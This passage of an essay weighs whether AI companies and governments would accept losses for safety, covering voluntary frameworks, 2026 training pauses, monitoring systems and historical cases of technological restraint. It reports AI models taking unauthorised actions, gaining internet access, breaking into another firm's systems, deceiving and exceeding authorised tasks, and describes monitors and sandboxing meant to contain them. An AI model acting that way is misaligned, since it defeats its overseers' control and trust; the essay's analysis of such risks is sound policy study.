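Nobody can yet observe the choice that premise 3 describes, because the leading developers are not a coordinated group. The closest evidence is what individual companies promise in their safety policies and what they did in 2026. A company that accepts a loss on its own would presumably also accept it if its rivals did the same. Refusal is only weak evidence against the premise, because a company that won't accept a loss alone might still do so as part of a group.

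### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish voluntary frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further work until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

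The framework's section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then relax its safeguards only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause became a focus of criticism when the framework came out.

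The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. But a second misaligned system adds to the danger. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A strict reading of OpenAI's first condition would therefore rule out most relaxation of safeguards against loss of control, but OpenAI decides how to read it.

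Anthropic has changed its position more since 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive explained the decision by saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

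Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two can differ a lot. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

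Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful companies would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledged in July that this situation had not yet arisen.

Google DeepMind takes a similar view. In its February 2025 framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Semafor reported that the company's chief executive shared Anthropic's doubts about slowing down alone.

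All three positions are conditional, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's have different defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has fallen short, while Anthropic adopts the stricter industry standard only once it is confident that rivals have met it. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's rule requires more restraint. Better inspections would matter more under Anthropic's rule, because they could lead Anthropic to adopt the stricter standard.

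A company can have good reasons for such conditions even if it takes the danger seriously. Roger Dearnaley gave an example in the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company might think AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the company is sure to lead without a delay, and a delay would raise the 80% to 82%, then delaying alone is worthwhile only if it raises the rival's chance of taking the lead by less than about nine percentage points. If everyone delays equally, the company keeps its lead and the full two-point gain.

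The clauses fit premise 3 reasonably well, since the companies say they would do more together than alone. But the promise doesn't require them to give up anything until their rivals cooperate. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so even its present conditions may change.

### Pauses, delays and restricted releases in 2026

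In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted losses that their policies had not clearly required of them.

| Date | Company | What it gave up | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From June | Anthropic | Selling its strongest model to everyone without added safeguards | Open-ended, with safeguards loosened in August and September | Possible misuse, especially in biology and cybersecurity |
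| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and signs of Critical cyber capability |
| Announced around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
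| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that model, but a successor came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Security of the model's weights, and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement |

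OpenAI's August pause may have held back particular models, but it did not stop the company's research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to figures it gave Fortune (2026).

The new safeguards caused a more lasting loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI promised not to bill customers for the increase. TechSpot reports that the system looks for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get around safeguards. If OpenAI cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes of an alert, the activity has to stop.

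That 20% is far above the roughly 1% overhead of Anthropic's newer classifiers, which guard against misuse, while OpenAI's system monitors the model itself for misconduct. If the monitored work uses half of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring raises the company's total computing use by 10%. This is still close to the small efficiency gap that Christiano thought society could handle.

OpenAI's framework also had its first test at the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already suspended much of its work on Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. It launched the model within about ten days of announcing the rating. OpenAI could restart fairly quickly despite the obligation to halt, partly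 because it writes the standard it has to meet.

Anthropic's summer pause shows how little outsiders may know about a voluntary slowdown. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

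OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's second pause, which was broader than the first because it covered evaluations as well as training. In an essay quoted by The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company's leaders wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but they did not quantify it.

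OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI lost the income from that model but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two for a newer one.

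Anthropic's restricted releases involve a different kind of loss. The safeguards on Fable 5 took useful abilities away from some customers, but Anthropic still had the less restricted Mythos 5. Restricting what customers can use doesn't necessarily slow the research that produces the next system. For that reason, the company aimed its two November measures at its own development work.

One of these measures delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capability to safety-related work,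 according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Models already on sale were unaffected.

### How much delay the measures produce

Delaying the start of one training run by six weeks can delay AI progress by much less. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and other models during the delay, so the run that starts in January may begin with better methods than the one planned for November.

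Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter than the one proposed for the group. Under its experimental rule, a model that advances the frontier cannot help with research on more capable models until 14 days after its training ends. Amodei proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

Lifland's group estimated how long such rules would delay two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

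| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, the group assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, assumptions it calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so developers could still use small improvements immediately. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

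A simpler calculation shows why the effect adds up. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, and researchers have to wait *w* days before using it. They fall behind by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days per generation. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait loses seven days and a 75-day wait loses about 37. Over four generations, the losses are 28 and 150 days. If a new model speeds up research by only 20%, the 14-day wait loses little more than two days per generation. Waiting periods therefore slow AI progress most when recursive self-improvement is strong, which is when their supporters most want it slowed.

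How much a delay reduces risk depends on what researchers do with the extra time. In the earlier example, a 30% risk falls by 18% of what remains each year, so an extra two months lowers it to about 29%, and two weeks to 29.8%. If safety work instead removes 63% of the remaining risk each year, the results are about 25% and 28.9%. Two or three days make a negligible difference in either case, although improving security and transferring staff could reduce the risk even without slowing capability.

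Lifland's group welcomes the 14-day rule partly as practice, and would lengthen the 60-to-90-day one. Amodei has put his own company, Anthropic, under the 14-day rule, a wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he would accept for everyone. Anthropic may be starting cautiously with an untested rule. But the difference also fits a company that is willing to give up more capability when its rivals have to do the same.

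### The September endorsements and what followed

Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September 2026, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

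David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before Washington made them. He wrote that failing to do so would show that their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

OpenAI began its second pause eight days later and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, it published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it proposed common limits based on perplexity. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised, and then announced its delay and its waiting period.

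Four companies publicly agreed with the idea, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed slowdowns since then. Musk and Hassabis attached no pause, limit or date to their endorsements.

### Restraint, convenience or lobbying

The companies may have taken these actions out of real concern about catastrophe, because delay suited them anyway, or to shape regulation. These motives may well overlap, and the evidence for them varies by action.

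The summer pauses are the weakest evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety. Any company whose agents had broken into another firm's systems would have needed to repair its test environments, whatever it thought about long-term risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Further attacks could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same.

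OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so heavily used. The report came out as Altman was discussing a possible joint pause with rivals. Pausing large training runs could have freed computers for paying customers, so OpenAI would have lost less by pausing. However, the shortage does not explain why OpenAI added a monitoring system that uses still more computing power.

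An online commenter went further, claiming that the August pause was an excuse for disappointing finances. The commenter gave no evidence, and the claim doesn't explain the security work that accompanied the pause. A dispute over staffing gives better grounds for doubt. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

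OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, since OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own test results. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the evidence would be stronger still if customers had wanted the model as it was.

No incident forced Anthropic to delay pretraining, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it gave up by doing so. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The risk of exposure would deter an outright lie, but a company can delay a run when it is convenient without anyone lying. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the original schedule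 with how Anthropic used its computers during the delay. Convenience is a less likely explanation for the transfer of more than 100 specialists, who would otherwise have been improving Anthropic's products.

The companies' plans to sell shares don't make their motives clear either. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It already had the new shareholders' money by then, though the delay risked disappointing them.

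Mowshowitz thinks that, across its wider record, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. That seems a fair description of both companies in 2026.

Sacks's suspicion that the aim was favourable rules also has some basis. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. If so, a six-week delay would be a small sacrifice for influence over the law.

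By Sacks's test, though, the two companies did better than he expected, because they slowed down before any law required it. The test also can't distinguish a company that wants to weaken regulation from one that wants a rule to bind its rivals. A company that fears the race would ask for such a rule because, as Dziuda says, a limit on everyone could leave each company better off. The companies' specific requests are more informative. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that merely comply. Those positions count against the charge of capture, but he stated them in an essay, which does not bind Anthropic when it lobbies over the wording of a bill.

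Even supporters of a slowdown thought the companies had done too little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Aguirre said in August that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

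The 2026 record supports a limited version of premise 3. Two leading developers accepted losses of days or weeks, largely on their own, and at least one of them says it would accept more if the law made everyone do so. If they are willing to lose six weeks when acting alone, a coordinated group would plausibly accept several months, but it does not follow that the group would accept many years or a tenfold loss of capability.

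### Time, autonomy and generality

Most of these losses are delays. A company that delays a model still expects to build it, and will have a more capable system when it does. Adopting a restricted design would instead mean giving up some of the system's autonomy, generality or ways of acting for as long as the restriction lasted.

Developers have restricted some of their models' channels of action inside their own laboratories. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and in August it required reduced privileges and isolated networks before much of the suspended Astra work could resume. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that ends a task and alerts a person when a model appears to be escaping its test environment. These are real limits, similar to the principle of least privilege, but they apply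 only while the model is in training or under test. The resulting model is still a general agent.

The 14-day rule limits a new model's scope by barring it from working on its successors for two weeks. It is the only measure in the table that directly restricts recursive self-improvement, but it expires whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Fable 5's safeguards limited the subjects it would help with, but not its autonomy.

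Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered to replace its general agents with question-answering systems, narrow services or anything like Scientist AI. Both companies still intend to build much more capable systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes closest to offering a lasting limit. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The Rupture Brief points out that they name no outside body to check whether a developer stays within such limits.

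## What states have given up, for AI and for other technologies

Governments can set rules for every company in their territory at once, but like companies, they have rivals. No government has yet had to choose between an unrestricted AI system and a safer one that does much less, so the best evidence about how they would choose comes from other technologies.

### Technologies left unused

Many people in the AI industry believe that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually build it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin calls this "a collective fatalism". Anyone who accepts it will see an indefinite pause as impractical and hope at best to slow development.

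Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks history shows that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. Grace lists valuable technologies that have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years without such worries. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

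*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, makes a similar case with more military examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Maas's preliminary list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt weapons leave little trace, and because people who do hear of one tend to assume it would never have worked.

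Lists like these can also make restraint look more common than it is. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early computer network, but not because they thought it was dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. The lists do show that people don't always build what they can. Looking more closely at a few cases helps show how large a loss states will accept for safety.

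### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons internationally. The United States gave up less than it might seem. Nixon's advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and American nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped poorer countries more than rich ones.

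The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Some of the officials involved had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails in the same way, when one side defects because it expects the other to. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

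Agreements on nuclear weapons lasted longer, partly because each side could count the other's missiles from space. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and gave up nationwide missile defences. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more, and their strategic warhead stocks kept growing into the 1980s. A cap on perplexity could fail in the same way if developers moved their effort to reinforcement learning.

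The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads each and let inspectors check. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But the United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. While the limits held, each side gave up extra weapons and a possible defence against missiles, but kept its deterrent because it still had enough weapons to destroy the other.

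An earlier attempt to give up far more had failed. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting the technology under an international authority that could carry out inspections and punish violators. The United States would surrender its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. It tested its own bomb three years later. If one country is ahead in AI when talks begin, negotiators could face much the same dispute over whether that country must give up its lead before reliable checks are in place.

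### CFCs, nuclear power and edited embryos

The most successful case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier. Governments agreed to halve production before researchers had fully settled what caused the hole, and later agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Every country has joined.

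Refrigeration was valuable, but using CFCs for it mattered much less. The largest producer, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, and chemical companies soon had substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Compliance was fairly easy to check because few factories made the chemicals and any large leak can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

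States have also accepted large losses without any agreement. In the early 1970s, American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. It decided on a faster phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023.

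Safety was only one reason for the decline. Reactors ran far over budget, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. Giving up nuclear power also did not always make people safer. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity. Germany's case shows that a rich democracy will unilaterally give up a valuable technology when voters fear it, even if the replacement may be more dangerous.

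Germline editing alters an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting child could pass on. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that about 70 countries prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. No global treaty covers it. A clinic could edit embryos in secret. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so before announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace sees germline editing as a good example of restraint because countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive.

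For now, states give up little by holding back from embryo editing. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes, and nobody knows how to edit them safely. Several American start-ups raised money for embryo-editing research in 2025, so the restraint may weaken as the technology improves.

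| Case | How valuable it seemed | Could others check? | Substitute | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | No | Nuclear weapons | No, the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Strategic nuclear limits | High | Yes, by satellite and later by inspection | The weapons each side kept | For decades, though the main treaties have now ended |
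| CFCs | Moderate | Mostly | New chemicals within a few years | Yes, with one large known breach |
| Civil nuclear power | Very high at first, lower as costs rose | Easily, but there was no agreement to check | Coal, gas and later renewables | Only in some countries |
| Germline editing | Low at present, possibly high later | Poorly | Embryo screening | So far, with few known breaches |

### Did restraint cost anyone a decisive advantage?

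Sceptics object that few of these technologies would have let one country dominate the others, whereas advanced AI might. They are right about CFCs, which no government saw as a way to gain power, and about nuclear energy, since Germany could burn coal and buy electricity from its neighbours instead. They are largely right about biological weapons too. The United States gave up weapons it considered nearly useless, while the Soviet Union, which valued them more, secretly kept them.

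The objection applies less clearly to germline editing, because a country whose citizens were healthier or more intelligent could gain a great deal. But the gain would take decades, since the edited children would have to grow up. A government that holds back this year loses almost nothing before the next election, and could start later if a rival did.

The most serious counterexample comes from nuclear weapons. A reliable missile shield might have let one superpower attack the other without fear of retaliation, and each agreed not to build one covering its whole territory. However, neither knew how to make such a shield work, and each expected the other to respond by building more missiles, so they gave up only a slim chance of a decisive advantage.

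States that abandoned nuclear programmes gave up more. A bomb would have given South Korea or Taiwan a powerful defence against a dangerous neighbour, but the United States pressed both to stop and offered them protection. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, as the threats it faced receded and the government prepared for the end of apartheid. So a state will sometimes give up a major military advantage if an ally protects it or if it no longer feels threatened. Neither condition would apply to the United States and China in an AI race, because no third country could protect either from the other.

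AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas points out that states tended to give up technologies that would have taken a long time to build, offered no profit along the way, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. AI earns money at every stage and has many developers. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so slowing AI would affect far more jobs and savings.

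Grace replies that building a superintelligent system brings no advantage if it would probably destroy the world, including the country that built it. A country that understood this would have no reason to build one. On this view, the objection assumes that the danger is small. But the argument would sway only a government that believed in the danger. Satellite images showed the ozone hole, and the world saw Chernobyl's reactor burn, but a permanent loss of control over AI may give no such warning.

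### What Washington asks of AI companies

The US government has asked AI companies for access and promises, but has not asked them to limit capability. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that an order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 directs federal agencies to ask companies for early access to their models. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing that draft after the industry objected, and that the final order cut the window to 30 days. A review before release delays customers' access to a model but does not stop the company from using it in its own research.

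Leading AI companies agreed in August to a voluntary framework for these reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders, including foreign governments that might have considered matching the framework, therefore could not tell which models it covered.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

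- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

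Audits and monitoring cost money, so the accord may add a little to the safety tax. But a company could follow all four steps while building the unrestricted system as fast as it can. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. President Joe Biden's administration had already obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from eight more that September.

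Congress could go further but has not yet done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It sets no general limit on capability. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

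In early December, members of Congress were also considering stricter controls on chip exports as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). These controls would reduce capability in China rather than in the United States, which is much easier for a legislature to vote for than a loss to its own country.

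Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says this makes strong AI laws much more likely, though they would still need Trump's signature.

### China's position

China's government says it takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. The country's most influential AI standards body released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in that version. Chinese authorities published a third version a year later, two days after Amodei's call for pacing. The third version updates the classification of risks and recommends technical and governance measures against them.

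China's foreign ministry at first responded coldly to the American calls for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warning against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he calls for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and says that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for this work.

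On 8 December, a reporter asked whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to the Chinese news report *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (张, 2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the call for safeguards and for a broad agreement through the United Nations, but did not say whether China would agree.

*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. Gao was not speaking for the government, but his remark fits its record. Chinese officials have acknowledged that AI could escape human control, but they have not committed the country to giving up any capability.

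The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. They announced both after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the steps towards cooperation (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

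The channel could help each side learn that the other also has trouble controlling its models, which might bring their beliefs closer together, but it does not require either to slow down. Trump explained his reluctance to do more with China by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." His statement and Mao's answer give each government little reason to expect restraint from the other.

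### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call therefore does not require any signatory to give up capability. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a binding version would have left out the two leading countries.

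Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose one. The proposal fits China's stated preference for working through the United Nations, while Trump prefers to let American companies police themselves. The Montreal Protocol began with fairly modest limits and became stricter, but even its first version required members to cut production.

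### What the public would give up

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

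People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast have not agreed to wait longer for a new medicine, pay more for software or see their pension fund lose money. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 57% of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay an extra $40. Support for slowing AI might fall just as sharply if pollsters told people what they would have to give up.

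Gallup came closer to testing this in 2025, when it found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But people who already think AI is moving too fast may see slower development as a benefit. A better test would be to ask people how many years they would wait for something they want, such as a cancer treatment, in return for a stated reduction in risk.

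Opinion also differs between countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An American president who agreed to slow down might please voters at home, but leaders in more enthusiastic countries would face less pressure to join.

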